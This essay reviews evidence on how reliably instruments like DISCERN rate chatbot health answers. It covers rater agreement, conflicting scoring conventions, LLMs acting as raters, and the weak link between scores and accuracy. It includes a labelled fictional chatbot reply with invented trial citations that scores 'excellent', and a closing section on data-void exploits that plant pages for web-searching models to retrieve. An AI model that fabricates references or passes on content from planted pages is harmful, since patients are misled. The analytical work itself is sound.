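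Results elsewhere vary by chatbot or criterion. Polat, Koncalıoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, tested replies about a common kind of knee pain. Ay (2025), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT-4 as an Online Outpatient Assistant in Puerperal Mastitis Management*, tested replies in Turkish about breast inflammation in nursing mothers. Ay calls the model ChatGPT-4 in the title but 4o mini in the methods.

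| Study | Raters | Replies | Chatbots and date of testing | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinufrancis and colleagues | 2 physicians | 20 | ChatGPT, ChatSonic; October 2023 | Kappa 0.02 and 0.27 (Global Quality Score), 0.08 and 0.04 (modified DISCERN) |
| Sallam and colleagues | 2 of CLEAR's developers | 20 | ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bing, Bard; 2023 | Kappa 0.35 to 0.88 (CLEAR) |
| Ay | 3 surgeons, 2 trainees | 15 | ChatGPT-4 or 4o mini; September 2024 | ICC 0.77 (five criteria together) |
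| Karakış Akcan and colleagues | 5 dental specialists | 288 | ChatGPT 3.5; June 2025 | ICC 0.90 (five-item Brief DISCERN) |
| Sidhu and colleagues | 3 surgeons | 24 | GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3; July 2025 | ICC 0.95 (DISCERN) |
| Polat and colleagues | 4 surgeons | 68 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp; September to November 2025 | ICC −0.30 to 0.73, by chatbot (DISCERN) |
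| Zhang and colleagues | 2 bowel specialists | 75 | ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek-V4-Flash; July 2026 | ICC 0.95 (DISCERN), 0.87 (EQIP); kappa 0.93 (Global Quality Score), 0.86 (JAMA) |

### What produces a high figure

In the cancer surgery study, Gemini averaged 72.3 out of 80, Grok 63.0, ChatGPT 48.0 and DeepSeek 47.1, while each chatbot's six replies had similar scores. These averages and their standard deviations imply that more than 90% of the variation among the 24 replies was between chatbots. Much of that variation comes from references. Gemini supplied them and ChatGPT didn't, and the three questions about sources and further reading account for 13 of the 24 points between the two. Three surgeons will easily agree on whether a reply lists its sources. The ICC of 0.95 shows that they could tell a Gemini reply from a ChatGPT reply, but it is much weaker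 evidence that they would agree on which of two Gemini replies was better.

Polat and colleagues calculated a separate ICC for each chatbot, so the figures exclude differences between chatbots. The results were 0.73 for GPT-5, 0.67 for DeepSeek, 0.42 for Gemini and −0.30 for Grok. An ICC can fall below zero when raters' disagreements about the same reply outweigh the differences between replies, and a negative value is best read as no measurable agreement. Half of Grok's replies had average scores between 54.25 and 56.75, so there was hardly any difference in quality between them, and even small gaps between the surgeons' scores could have produced a negative ICC.

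The disagreement still affected the study's main finding. When Polat and colleagues averaged the four surgeons' marks for each reply, GPT-5 scored significantly lower than the other three chatbots. When they used the median instead, the difference between the chatbots was no longer significant (p = 0.38). A reader who saw only the first analysis might choose a chatbot based on it.

CLEAR's kappas follow the same pattern. Bing's five replies all scored between 24 and 25 out of 25, and its kappa was the lowest of the four, at 0.35. ChatGPT 3.5 had the highest kappa, at 0.88. It scored between 21 and 24 on four questions but only 11.5 on whether kissing can transmit AIDS. The same two developers rated every reply using their own criteria, so differences in how well they understood the criteria are unlikely to explain the gap. Their kappa was higher for ChatGPT 3.5 because one of its replies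 was conspicuously bad and they agreed on that.

Averaging over raters also raises the figure. An ICC can describe the marks of one rater or the average mark of several, and the average is steadier because individual quirks partly cancel out. Polat and colleagues report the second kind, since they compared chatbots on averages. The figure for a single surgeon follows from a standard formula, where k is the number of raters:

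single-rater ICC = average ICC / (k − (k − 1) × average ICC)

For GPT-5 this gives 0.733 / (4 − 3 × 0.733) ≈ 0.41. A researcher who plans to have one surgeon score the replies should use 0.41, not 0.73, as the estimate of reliability. Polat and colleagues also used a version of the ICC that ignores consistent differences in how harshly raters score, whereas Karakış Akcan and colleagues used the stricter version, which counts them.

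A single agreement score for all criteria can hide disagreement on the most important ones. Ay's five raters marked each reply for length, clear language, accuracy, agreement with guidelines and safety. The ICC was 0.77 for all five criteria together, which researchers usually call good, but 0.41 for accuracy and 0.40 for safety. The two trainees gave lower average marks for accuracy (3.9 and 4.1) than the three surgeons (4.7 to 5.0). For agreement with guidelines, the averages ranged from 3.1 for one trainee to 4.9 for two of the surgeons. A panel of only the surgeons would have given the same replies higher marks, with smaller differences between raters.

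Preparing raters also helps, because otherwise much of the disagreement comes from different readings of the questions. Zhang and colleagues had their two specialists score about a tenth of the replies, discuss the results and settle how to apply each instrument before they rated everything separately. Karakış Akcan and colleagues went through the criteria with their five raters. The surgeons in the knee study had no such session. Agreement after preparation can be very high. Nearly all the rectal prolapse replies received a Global Quality Score of 4, and the two specialists must have differed on hardly any reply to reach a kappa of 0.93 with scores so uniform.

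Two raters who agree on a scoring rule become consistent with each other, but other raters may follow a different rule. If two pairs of raters settled how to score DISCERN's question about aims in opposite ways, both pairs would report excellent agreement, but their total scores for the same reply would differ.

Differences of this kind may partly explain why one model's scores vary so much between studies. ChatGPT 5.5 had a median DISCERN score of 44 on rectal prolapse in July 2026. In the same month Chen and colleagues gave it 33 on primary aldosteronism, and *Public-facing health information on achalasia generated by large language models* reports a score of 67 on achalasia, a rare swallowing disorder. On the usual bands, these scores are fair, poor and excellent, respectively. The studies also used different questions and treated inapplicable items differently, so the raters may not be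 the main cause. Still, the 34-point range is more than three times the largest gap between chatbots within any of the three studies.

### The Oxford synthesis

*Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions* (Whittaker and Sun, 2025) covers 42 studies, published between 2022 and July 2025, that scored chatbot replies with DISCERN and measured their readability. The studies contained 86 tests, mostly of ChatGPT 3, 3.5 and 4. In 49 tests, the replies averaged "good" or better.

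Whittaker and Sun found no study that reported training its raters, although the instrument's developers had recommended it. Nineteen of the 42 studies used only one or two raters. In one study of orthodontic questions, scores for the same replies differed by 60 points on a scale with a 64-point range. Its raters included patients and dental students as well as orthodontists, so the difference is an extreme case of the gap between lay and professional raters that the 1999 test had shown. Whittaker and Sun suggest that untrained doctors may also rely on professional habit and reward technical detail over clarity.

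Tests with three or more raters averaged 55.1 points, and those with one or two averaged 50.8. This difference is about as large as the one between more and less capable chatbots in 2024, which averaged 56.3 and 51.6. Studies with more raters may have differed in other ways, and nothing suggests that adding a rater makes a reply better. But the comparison shows that the chatbot has a small effect on scores compared with everything else that varies between studies. A statistical model combining the number of questions, the chatbot and year, and the journal's standing explained only 23% of the variation in scores.

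Thirty-one studies didn't describe how they had asked the questions, so some may have left earlier questions in the chat, where they could influence later replies. Almost all asked each question only once, so agreement between raters applies to a single reply per question, and asking again might have produced a different one. Whittaker and Sun used GRADE to rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence as very low. They recommend training raters, using more than two raters, and stating whether the chat was cleared between questions.

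### One reply, several scores

The Oxford synthesis excluded studies that had altered DISCERN, except those that had used only the first 15 questions and so lacked the overall rating. For these, Whittaker and Sun estimated the missing rating as the average of the other 15 scores. When tested on studies that reported every item, this method gave totals within a point of the true ones, but many other changes to DISCERN are harder to correct for.

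In *Assessing the quality and readability of patient education materials on chemotherapy cardiotoxicity*, Stephenson-Moe, Behers and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots in August 2024 about heart damage from cancer drugs. They dropped DISCERN's questions on sources, dates and further help because, they said, chatbots don't routinely give references. They also replaced the rater's overall judgment with the average of the remaining 12 marks. On this measure, ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Meta AI averaged 4.2 out of 5. That score doesn't measure whether a patient could check what the chatbots wrote. The two raters settled their differences by discussion, and the agreed marks don't show how far apart their original marks were. Zhang and colleagues also used agreed marks, but they first calculated agreement from the original ones.

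Karakış Akcan and colleagues removed the quality-of-life question from Brief DISCERN, partly because short replies seldom covered the subject and the researchers expected the question to make scoring less consistent. Removing an item that raters find difficult is an easy way to raise agreement, but it is a poor way to prepare an instrument for contested questions, where balance and uncertainty are the hardest things to judge and also the most important.

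*Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials*, published in July 2026, defends keeping the questions on sources and dates. It argues that low marks on them are a real finding about chatbot output, and that they don't distort comparisons because every model received the same prompt and none supplied references. The first argument is sound, but the second holds only if the chatbots all behave alike. In the cancer surgery study, four chatbots received the same prompt and only Gemini supplied references.

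Researchers also disagree about how to score something that is absent. Chen and colleagues gave it the lowest mark, while Zhang and colleagues, using EQIP, left the item out. Sidhu and colleagues recorded an average of 0 for missing sources, although the scale they describe starts at 1.

These choices can change the label a reply receives. Suppose a reply got exactly the average marks that the surgeons in Sidhu and colleagues' study gave ChatGPT. The table uses the same bands as most of these studies, where 39 to 50 is fair and 51 to 62 is good.

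| Convention | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 questions, missing sources marked 0, as Sidhu and colleagues did | 48.0 out of 80 | Fair |
| All 16 questions, missing sources marked 1 | 51.0 out of 80 | Good |
| First 15 questions only, as Ay did, missing sources marked 1 | About 47 out of 75 | Fair |
| 12 questions, averaged, as Stephenson-Moe and colleagues did | 3.7 out of 5 (equal to 59 out of 80) | Good |

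The third row is lower than the second because the maximum falls to 75 while the cut-offs stay the same. The reply is close to a cut-off, so a small change in its score could change its rating. Many other replies are also close to one, given that the average score in the Oxford synthesis was about 53.

The same score can also be labelled differently. *Large language models and child mortality*, a 2026 study of ChatGPT, Claude, Bing AI and Gemini, describes an overall median of 34 as "generally high reliability", but 34 is poor on the bands above. A reader comparing two studies therefore needs the marks for each question, or at least the list of questions, the maximum total and how each study treated missing items.

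### Language models as raters

A language model could score thousands of replies by the same convention, if its scores matched those of careful human raters. An earlier attempt at automation, *AutoDiscern* (2019), used neural networks to answer Brief DISCERN's questions about web pages. On average, the networks gave the right answer 81% of the time, or 86% when they could leave a fifth of the cases undecided. Two human raters had agreed with each other on 94% of answers. None of these percentages are corrected for chance agreement, so they overstate how well both the networks and the raters did.

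*ChatGPT's Ability to Assess Quality and Readability of Online Medical Information* reports an early test, from 2023, of a chatbot as a rater. ChatGPT scored nine texts on all 16 DISCERN questions. Its scores differed significantly from those of three human reviewers on six questions, and were higher on five of those six. Its three rounds of scoring did not differ significantly from one another, which the paper presents as a sign of precision. But a statistical test on only nine texts can easily miss real differences, and ChatGPT often changed its score for the same question about the same text.

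Blackman and colleagues ran a larger test with GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and o3. They searched for studies since 2019 that gave the exact address of a web page and its DISCERN score from human raters, and retrieved archived copies of 42 such pages. Each model scored the pages under four kinds of prompt: a plain request for a score, questions about one item at a time, a request with DISCERN's guidance added, and item-by-item questions with the guidance.

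The three models' scores showed weak to moderate agreement with the human scores. All three scored bad pages too high and good pages too low. The combined prompt helped a little, particularly with o3, which did better than the newer GPT-5.2. When the models scored nine of the pages ten times each, the highest and lowest totals for the same page differed by 17.5 points on average and by as much as 43. Each of the middle bands is only 12 points wide, so repeating the request could easily change a page's label.

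Averaging the models' repeated scores didn't bring them closer to the human scores, because averaging cancels random variation but not a consistent pull towards the middle. Blackman and colleagues note that one would expect this pull from a system predicting a noisy, subjective measurement, since a guess near the average is seldom very wrong. The human scores came from many teams with their own conventions, so even a perfect rater would not have matched them all. These differences account for some of the disagreement between models and people, but not for the variation among each model's own repeated scores.

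People can apply DISCERN more consistently than this. In *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information*, a 2026 study of type 2 diabetes, three human raters' scores for websites correlated at 0.88 to 0.92. Correlation ignores constant differences in how harshly raters score, so the three may have agreed less than these figures suggest, but they put the sites in nearly the same order. ChatGPT's scores for websites differed notably from the human raters' scores.

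*Evaluating the quality of medical content on YouTube using large language models* found more mixed agreement between models and experts, ranging from far below chance to 0.82 on a version of kappa that assumes all marks are equally likely by chance. Every model gave the videos higher marks than the experts did, and adding scoring guidelines to the prompt improved the results. The high marks may come from a pull towards the middle of the scale, since a rater who favours middling marks will score too high when most of the material is poor. Scoring too high is the more harmful error for anyone who wants to catch bad health information. OpenAI has since released newer models that may do better, but a researcher would need to check them on pages with known scores before relying on them.

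### Rare and disputed conditions

Most of the questions behind the agreement figures have fairly settled answers. The questions closest to a contested topic are about platelet-rich plasma for osteoarthritis, a treatment in which a doctor injects a concentrate of the patient's own blood into a worn joint. Specialists disagree about whether it works better than a placebo injection. *Assessment of the Quality and Readability of Information Provided by ChatGPT* (2024) reports DISCERN ICCs of 0.67 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 0.83 for ChatGPT-4 on these questions.

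Raters can agree quite well about replies on a disputed treatment, since they can answer most of DISCERN's questions without a view on whether the injections work. ChatGPT-4 cited sources more often than its predecessor. Its scores were also more spread out (36 to 62, compared with 37 to 51), and a wider spread by itself tends to raise the ICC.

Agreement is harder to interpret on the questions that do call for a view. Suppose a reply about lingering Lyme symptoms says that further antibiotics don't help, and two raters judge how balanced it is. Two doctors who follow the Infectious Diseases Society of America might both give it a 5. If one of them belonged to the International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society instead, the scores might be 5 and 2. The first pair would have the higher kappa, but the second pair's scores would be more informative, because the disagreement shows that the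 reply left out one side. DISCERN's panel was similarly divided over chronic fatigue syndrome, but its kappa of 0.53 also covers heart attack and endometriosis.

Independent raters are hard to find for rare diseases. One expert centre treats most Dutch patients with Barth syndrome, so two Dutch specialists rating answers about it are likely to be colleagues, and their agreement would partly reflect how that centre practises. A researcher could recruit a second pair from another country or from a patient organisation, then separately report agreement on balance and on uncertainty, both within and between the pairs. If the raters in each pair agreed but the two pairs did not, averaging all four scores would produce a score that none of the raters gave.

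## Does a high score mean that the answer is correct?

Researchers test whether high-scoring texts are correct by scoring the same texts twice, once with the instrument and once against an answer key. DISCERN's developers ruled out using it to judge accuracy, but scores might still correlate with accuracy, because writers who name their sources and describe risks may also be careful with facts. Three studies of websites tested this between 2002 and 2008, with mixed results.

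### Websites on fever, depression and breast cancer

Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, compared 100 web pages about treating a child's fever at home with advice from authoritative sources. Three features were associated with accuracy: an organisation's web domain, a copyright notice and the logo of HONcode, a code of conduct for health websites. Naming an author, the author's medical credentials and being current were not. Two of the four JAMA benchmarks, authorship and currency, therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right. The three features that were associated with accuracy are specific to websites, so a chatbot's reply has none of them.

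DISCERN scores matched accuracy much better in a study of depression websites. In *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers*, Griffiths and Christensen (2005) counted how many of 20 points from an Oxford depression guideline each of 24 sites got right. Two other mental health professionals rated the same sites with DISCERN, as did three consumers who had experienced depression but had never worked in mental health. The professionals' DISCERN scores correlated with the guideline scores at 0.80, and the consumers' at 0.62. Because different people produced the DISCERN and guideline scores, a rater's general liking for a site can't explain the correlation.

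If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.80 means that the higher-scoring of two sites is also closer to the guideline about 80% of the time. For a correlation of 0.62, the figure is about 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. Griffiths and Christensen warn that scores with correlations of this size will misclassify some sites. They also cite three earlier studies with professional raters. Two found an association between DISCERN scores and scientific accuracy, and one found no clear relationship.

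The professionals' prior knowledge may partly explain their correlation of 0.80 with the guideline. Among the DISCERN questions, the one on relevance correlated best with the guideline (0.88) and the one on dates worst (0.37). The hints for the relevance question ask whether the treatment recommendations are "realistic or appropriate", which an expert on depression can hardly judge without using that expertise. The consumers' correlation of 0.62 is probably closer to what DISCERN achieves without expert knowledge. Google's PageRank, an automatic measure of how many important pages link to a site, did almost as well (0.59).

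The guideline score also measured coverage as much as correctness. A site lost a point whether it omitted one of the 20 items or got it wrong, and the average site earned only 3.6 points. A text also gets more marks on DISCERN if it describes more aspects of treatment. The correlation may therefore come largely from sites that covered little and did badly on both measures. Chatbots can write at length about anything, so their mistakes are less likely to be omissions.

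*Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective* (2008) tested whether quality criteria could identify web pages with errors. The researchers ran 15 searches about breast cancer on five search engines and found 343 pages. Two clinicians checked the pages and found 41 inaccurate statements on 18 of them. None of the 15 quality criteria tested reliably identified those 18 pages, alone or in combination. The number of criteria a page met had a correlation of only −0.13 with the presence of errors.

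That correlation looks weaker than it is because errors were so rare. With 18 faulty pages out of 343, even criteria that separated faulty from sound pages perfectly would give a correlation of only about −0.5, again assuming a bell curve. On the same assumption, a reader who discarded the lower-scoring half of the pages would have removed about 13 faulty pages and nearly 160 sound ones, leaving about five faulty pages. A score like this helps somewhat in choosing among many pages but very little in deciding whether to trust a particular one.

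A page's topic predicted errors better than the quality criteria did. Pages that covered complementary and alternative medicine had about 16 times the odds of containing an error. Many of these treatments are untested or disputed, so a reader might have suspected errors from the topic alone, but the quality criteria missed them.

### Chatbot replies on migraine and heart failure

Studies that apply DISCERN to chatbots often do not check whether the answers are accurate. Polat and colleagues state that they did not separately assess factual errors or harmful recommendations. *ChatGPT-5.4 in health education* describes replies about surgery as "clinically plausible" and adds that nobody had independently verified them.

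Aljaafari, Aljumah and colleagues (2026) compared quality scores with accuracy in *Evaluation of Arabic-Language AI Chatbot Responses to Migraine-Related Questions*. In January 2026 they asked ChatGPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 25 questions in Arabic. Four neurologists rated the 100 replies on DISCERN's first eight questions, the Global Quality Score and a five-point accuracy scale tied to headache guidelines. Accuracy correlated at 0.41 with DISCERN scores and at 0.77 with the Global Quality Score.

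These two figures are hard to compare with the ones for depression sites. The same neurologists used all three scales, so a reply that impressed them could score higher on each, which inflates the correlations. This probably explains much of the 0.77, since a neurologist who has just judged a reply's accuracy will naturally consider it when giving an overall mark. On the other hand, the average accuracy mark was about 4.7 out of 5 and only one reply counted as inaccurate, so there was little variation in accuracy for any other score to track.

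The chatbots differed clearly on DISCERN but not significantly on accuracy. Grok averaged 3.8 for naming its sources, while the other three averaged between 1.3 and 1.6. DeepSeek scored highest on further help and uncertainty. It also averaged 4.8 for dates but only 1.3 for sources, a combination that the DISCERN handbook doesn't allow. Applying that rule would have lowered DeepSeek's total for the same replies.

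*Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* (Qin, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test of accuracy. The researchers asked four chatbots 108 questions about heart failure in August 2025. Two reviewers checked all 432 replies against a 2022 American guideline and other evidence, and counted those with at least one clinically meaningful statement that was wrong, unsupported or misleading.

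| Chatbot, August 2025 | Web search | Replies with an error, out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | 6 (5.6%) |
| ChatGPT | No | 8 (7.4%) |
| Copilot | Yes | 10 (9.3%) |
| Perplexity | Yes | 16 (14.8%) |

DeepSeek, the chatbot with the fewest errors, also generally had the best quality scores. This is modest evidence in favour of the instruments. Four chatbots are too few to establish a pattern, and both reviewers who looked for errors were also among the three people who rated quality.

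The score also depends on which questions the rating instrument includes. Qin and colleagues used a 12-question version of DISCERN that left out the items that depend on sources. Copilot and Perplexity searched the web, and in other studies they have scored higher because they show links. With the full instrument, Perplexity's score would probably have risen relative to the others, even though it made the most errors.

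### Questions without an answer key

Each of these tests depended on a reference standard that the researchers could treat as correct. For fever, depression, migraine and heart failure they had guidelines or other authoritative sources, and for breast cancer they had two clinicians who could recognise a false statement. This kind of test does not work when the evidence on a question is sparse or contested.

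When the guideline did not cover a statement, reviewers in the study by Qin and colleagues looked for other consistent evidence, and they could count a clinically meaningful statement as an error if it lacked support. This rule works for heart failure, which has been studied in trials for decades. But for exercise in spinal muscular atrophy, advice to train and advice to rest would both lack firm support, so a reviewer could mark either as an error. The error rate would then measure how often chatbots gave advice rather than how often they were wrong.

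On contested questions, the same scores can count as evidence for or against an instrument's validity, depending on which guideline researchers use to judge correctness. Suppose that researchers collect replies on whether to take more antibiotics for lingering Lyme symptoms, that every reply takes one side, and that DISCERN scores correlate at 0.3 with correctness under the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guideline. Every reply that is right by that guideline is wrong by the International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society's, and vice versa, so switching guidelines would change the correlation to −0.3.

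Validating an instrument on settled questions gives only weak grounds for trusting it on unsettled ones. In the depression study, sites with a health professional involved averaged 7.2 guideline points out of 20, and the others averaged 1.4. DISCERN may have succeeded because organisations with clinical staff tend both to follow guidelines and to write full, careful pages. When no guideline exists, those organisations will still write careful pages but have nothing reliable to follow.

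In *Cannabis for pain*, Ng, Dzisiak and Saini (2021) used DISCERN to rate 36 websites about this disputed treatment. The average score was 48.9 out of 75, which is usually classed as fair. Sites that sold cannabis products scored lowest and general health portals highest, so the scores gave some useful information even without an answer key. But Ng and colleagues also found websites that cited studies of cannabis's benefits and left out studies of its risks. A site can do this and still get full marks for naming its sources, and a rater who doesn't know the rest of the literature won't see what is missing.

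### What separates the chatbots

If scores don't mainly follow accuracy, something else must explain why chatbots score differently. *Large language models and child mortality*, mentioned earlier, may help identify it because it reports DISCERN's sections separately. Four paediatricians rated chatbot replies to 25 popular search queries about the main causes of death in children under five. The replies date from September 2024. The table gives the median scores.

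| Chatbot | Trustworthiness (questions 1–8) | Treatment (questions 9–15) | Overall (question 16) | Total | Accuracy, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing AI | 28 | 11 | 3 | 42 | 4 |
| Gemini | 20.5 | 9 | 3 | 35 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 17 | 11.5 | 3 | 32 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 10 | 3 | 29 | 4 |

Nearly all of Bing's lead comes from the first section, probably because Bing showed its sources. Three of the eight questions concern sources, their dates and further help, and going from the lowest to the highest mark on all three adds 12 points. Naming sources also makes a high mark for balance possible, because the handbook doesn't allow one for a text that reveals no sources. Together these effects could account for the whole 13-point gap between Bing and Claude. The paper credits Bing with the best citation of sources. The section totals are consistent with this explanation but can't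 prove it, because they don't show which questions produced the gap.

Other studies support this. A month earlier, Stephenson-Moe and colleagues had compared Copilot (formerly Bing AI) with three other chatbots, leaving out those three questions. All four averaged between 4.6 and 4.8 out of 5 on the rest of the first section. In *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, a 2026 study of questions about tight foreskin, Copilot and Perplexity scored higher than ChatGPT and Gemini on DISCERN (45 and 43, against 39 for each), EQIP and the JAMA benchmarks. But on the Global Quality Score, which has no item for sources, Copilot tied with ChatGPT and Gemini, and Perplexity came last.

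Sources can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, from March 2026, Perplexity scored 53.5 and ChatGPT 5.2 scored 60. In *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care*, from October 2026, Claude averaged 43.7 on skin cancer treatment and Copilot averaged 36. Raters also differ in how severely they mark down missing sources. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses*, on fasting with kidney disease, reports averages of 3.8 for ChatGPT-5 and 3.9 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the question about sources, but notes that neither gave explicit citations. Under the handbook's rules, both would have scored 1 on that question.

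The chatbots' treatment scores in the child-mortality study were close because only two of the 25 queries asked about treatment. The others included "What is prematurity" and "When is world prematurity day", which a good reply can answer without mentioning treatment. The scores of 9 to 11.5 are just above the treatment section's minimum of 7, so they are weak evidence of how well the chatbots would advise a parent on treatment.

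The overall median score of 34 is poor by the usual bands, although the paper describes it as high reliability. Only Bing reached the next band, fair. Because the scale starts at 16, a score of 34 is little more than a quarter of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest.

The same paediatricians gave every chatbot a median of 4 out of 5 for accuracy, so "poor" would also be a misleading summary. Their combined marks for accuracy, completeness and clarity had a median of 12 out of 15 for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 11 for Bing and Claude, even though Bing and Claude were the best and worst chatbots on DISCERN.

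### Scoring a false answer

An invented case shows how far a DISCERN score and the truth can come apart. Many of the examples in Charnock's handbook concern "Jones' disease", a fictitious illness. Suppose that large trials have found copper tablets useless against Jones' disease and harmful to the liver, and that the untreated disease scars the lungs. Someone asks a chatbot about the tablets and gets this reply, which cites two trials that don't exist:

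> This answer is for adults with Jones' disease who are deciding whether to take copper tablets. It explains how the tablets work, their benefits and their risks, but doesn't cover children. Copper helps the lungs repair themselves (Smith, 2024). In two trials, the tablets stopped weight loss and eased breathlessness within weeks (Smith, 2024; Patel, 2025). Some people feel sick at first, and doctors can't predict who will. Most people can work and travel as usual. Waiting is safe too, because the disease doesn't harm the lungs (Patel, 2025). Inhalers and breathing exercises are other options, and may suit people who can't swallow tablets. Before you decide, you could ask your doctor which treatment to try first and talk it over with your family.
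>
> Sources: Smith A. Copper tablets for Jones' disease. *Journal of Lung Trials*, 2024. Patel R. Two-year results of copper treatment. *Journal of Lung Trials*, 2025.
>
> Further help: Jones' Disease Association, 1 High Street, Newtown, telephone 555 0100.

A second chatbot gives a short reply that is true:

> Copper tablets don't help people with Jones' disease and can damage the liver. Without treatment the disease scars the lungs, so it's best to ask a specialist soon about other treatments.

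A rater who follows the handbook could mark them like this:

| Question | False reply | True reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Aims | 5 | 1 | Only the false reply opens with its scope and audience |
| 2 Aims achieved | 5 | – | Raters skip this question if a text states no aims |
| 3 Relevance | 5 | 5 | Both address what the user asked |
| 4 Sources | 5 | 1 | References beside the claims and in a list |
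| 5 Dates | 5 | 1 | A year for every source |
| 6 Balance | 4 | 3 | Calm wording and two sources, but a focus on one treatment; no high mark without sources |
| 7 Further help | 5 | 1 | Full contact details |
| 8 Uncertainty | 5 | 1 | Side effects that doctors can't predict |
| 9 How it works | 5 | 1 | A mechanism, whether or not it is real |
| 10 Benefits | 5 | 1 | Any benefit is enough |
| 11 Risks | 5 | 5 | Any risk is enough |
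| 12 No treatment | 5 | 5 | Any clear outcome of waiting is enough |
| 13 Quality of life | 5 | 1 | Work and travel |
| 14 Other options | 5 | 3 | Named alternatives, against a bare mention of "other treatments" |
| 15 Shared decisions | 4 | 2 | A question for the doctor and a prompt to involve the family |
| 16 Overall | 5 | 1 | Mostly high marks, against mostly low ones |
| **Total** | **78** | **32** | |

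By the usual bands, the false reply's score is excellent and the true reply's is poor. A stricter rater might give the false reply 4 on questions 3, 9, 13, 14 and 16, and 3 on questions 6, 8 and 15. Its total would then be 69, which is still excellent.

Length accounts for much of the difference. A full and correct reply with real references would score far above 32, but it could at best tie with the false one. It would score lower if the rater gave it a 1 on question 10 because copper tablets have no benefit to describe. The instrument's rules neither reward nor penalize an answer for being false.

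Without its references, the false reply would score 1 on questions 4 and 5 and 3 on balance, for a total of 69. Without the association's details as well, it would score 65. The total loss of 13 points equals the gap between Bing and Claude, and it has nothing to do with whether the tablets work. Real replies without references usually score below 65. In *Evaluation of the quality of information provided by ChatGPT*, which covers surgery for a torn biceps tendon, ChatGPT's replies scored 0 out of 4 on the JAMA benchmarks and averaged 44.3 on DISCERN.

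Even a specialist who knew the truth about copper tablets would have few ways to lower the score. They could reasonably give the reply 1 for relevance, because the recommendation isn't appropriate, and 1 each for balance and overall quality, but it would still total 67. The most dangerous statements fall under the questions on benefits, risks and no treatment, which only require the reply to mention those topics. Cruder falsehoods do lose marks. A reply would score lower on uncertainty if it promised that the tablets cure everyone, and lower on balance if it told scare stories about rival treatments, but a chatbot that writes in a measured tone avoids both penalties.

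Other instruments do penalise errors. *Evaluating the effectiveness and limitations of online health information tools* (Alhlayl and Alzghaibi, 2025) describes a scale for medicines information, based on the Keystone criteria, that gives up to two points for each criterion and deducts two if the information is inaccurate. On this scale, the reply about the copper tablets could lose points for the mechanism, the benefits and the risks. But the rater would have to know the right answers, as with CLEAR's accuracy item.

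The references in the example are invented, but real chatbots have shown the same problem. They have described bixonimania, a disease that researchers made up, as if it were real.

### The case for the instruments

A defender of DISCERN can fairly object that this example tests it for a purpose its developers ruled out. They built it to help people judge whether a text is a usable basis for a choice, and its questions suit that purpose. A reader who looks up Smith (2024) will find no such trial and may begin to doubt the rest of the answer, while the short true reply gives its reader nothing to look up. Charnock also recommends the instrument as a checklist for authors and for finding points to raise with a doctor, and neither use requires a score that reflects accuracy.

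This defence is strongest for contested questions. A patient deciding whether to take more antibiotics for lingering Lyme symptoms needs to know the options, their risks and what may happen without treatment, whichever medical society turns out to be right. A rater can check whether a reply includes this information without settling the dispute, so the instruments measure something useful even when there is no agreed correct answer.

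The total score becomes misleading when researchers turn it into a word such as "excellent" or "reliable", because most readers will take the word as a judgment of factual accuracy. References help only if somebody checks them. A rater who looked up the sources would have caught both invented trials within a few minutes, but DISCERN doesn't require raters to do this.

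## What do AI systems say when reliable sources are scarce?

A rater can find a chatbot's invented references by looking them up. This check is much weaker when a cited page exists but makes false claims, and for some questions nearly all the pages available are false. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) describes how this happens with search engines. Golebiewski and boyd define a data void as a search term for which the relevant material is limited, missing or deeply problematic.

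Their most ordinary example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. In 2018, Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly weather and directory entries that websites generate automatically for every town in the country. Anyone could have written a new page about the town and got it into those first results fairly easily. Other voids appear when news breaks and people search for a name that nobody has written about yet, or involve a phrase that only one political group uses.

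A data void differs from a sparse question because it depends on the words someone types. Exercise in spinal muscular atrophy is a sparse question, but a search can still turn up the Dutch guideline. Compression stockings have firm evidence behind them, yet a traveller who searches for them under a new brand name may find only the seller's website. Golebiewski and boyd argue that closing a void requires someone to publish good pages, because new bad pages soon replace any that are removed. With a sparse question, nobody can publish a firm answer until someone has done the research.

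### Training data and live search

Material from a data void can reach a chatbot's answer through training, in which a model learns patterns from an enormous collection of text. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that most of this text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has collected web pages since 2007. People filter the collection, but a page that looks credible can get through. The finished model contains no record of which page a claim came from, so neither users nor raters can trace the claim to its source.

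Material can also enter an answer through a live web search. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model turns the user's question into search queries, retrieves pages, selects from them and writes an answer, usually with links. An unfamiliar term is especially likely to trigger a search, because the model learned little or nothing about it in training. A new page can appear in answers within weeks through search, while a page that enters through training has to wait for the next model. Links also make the search route easier to audit, although they cover only the pages that the answer cites.

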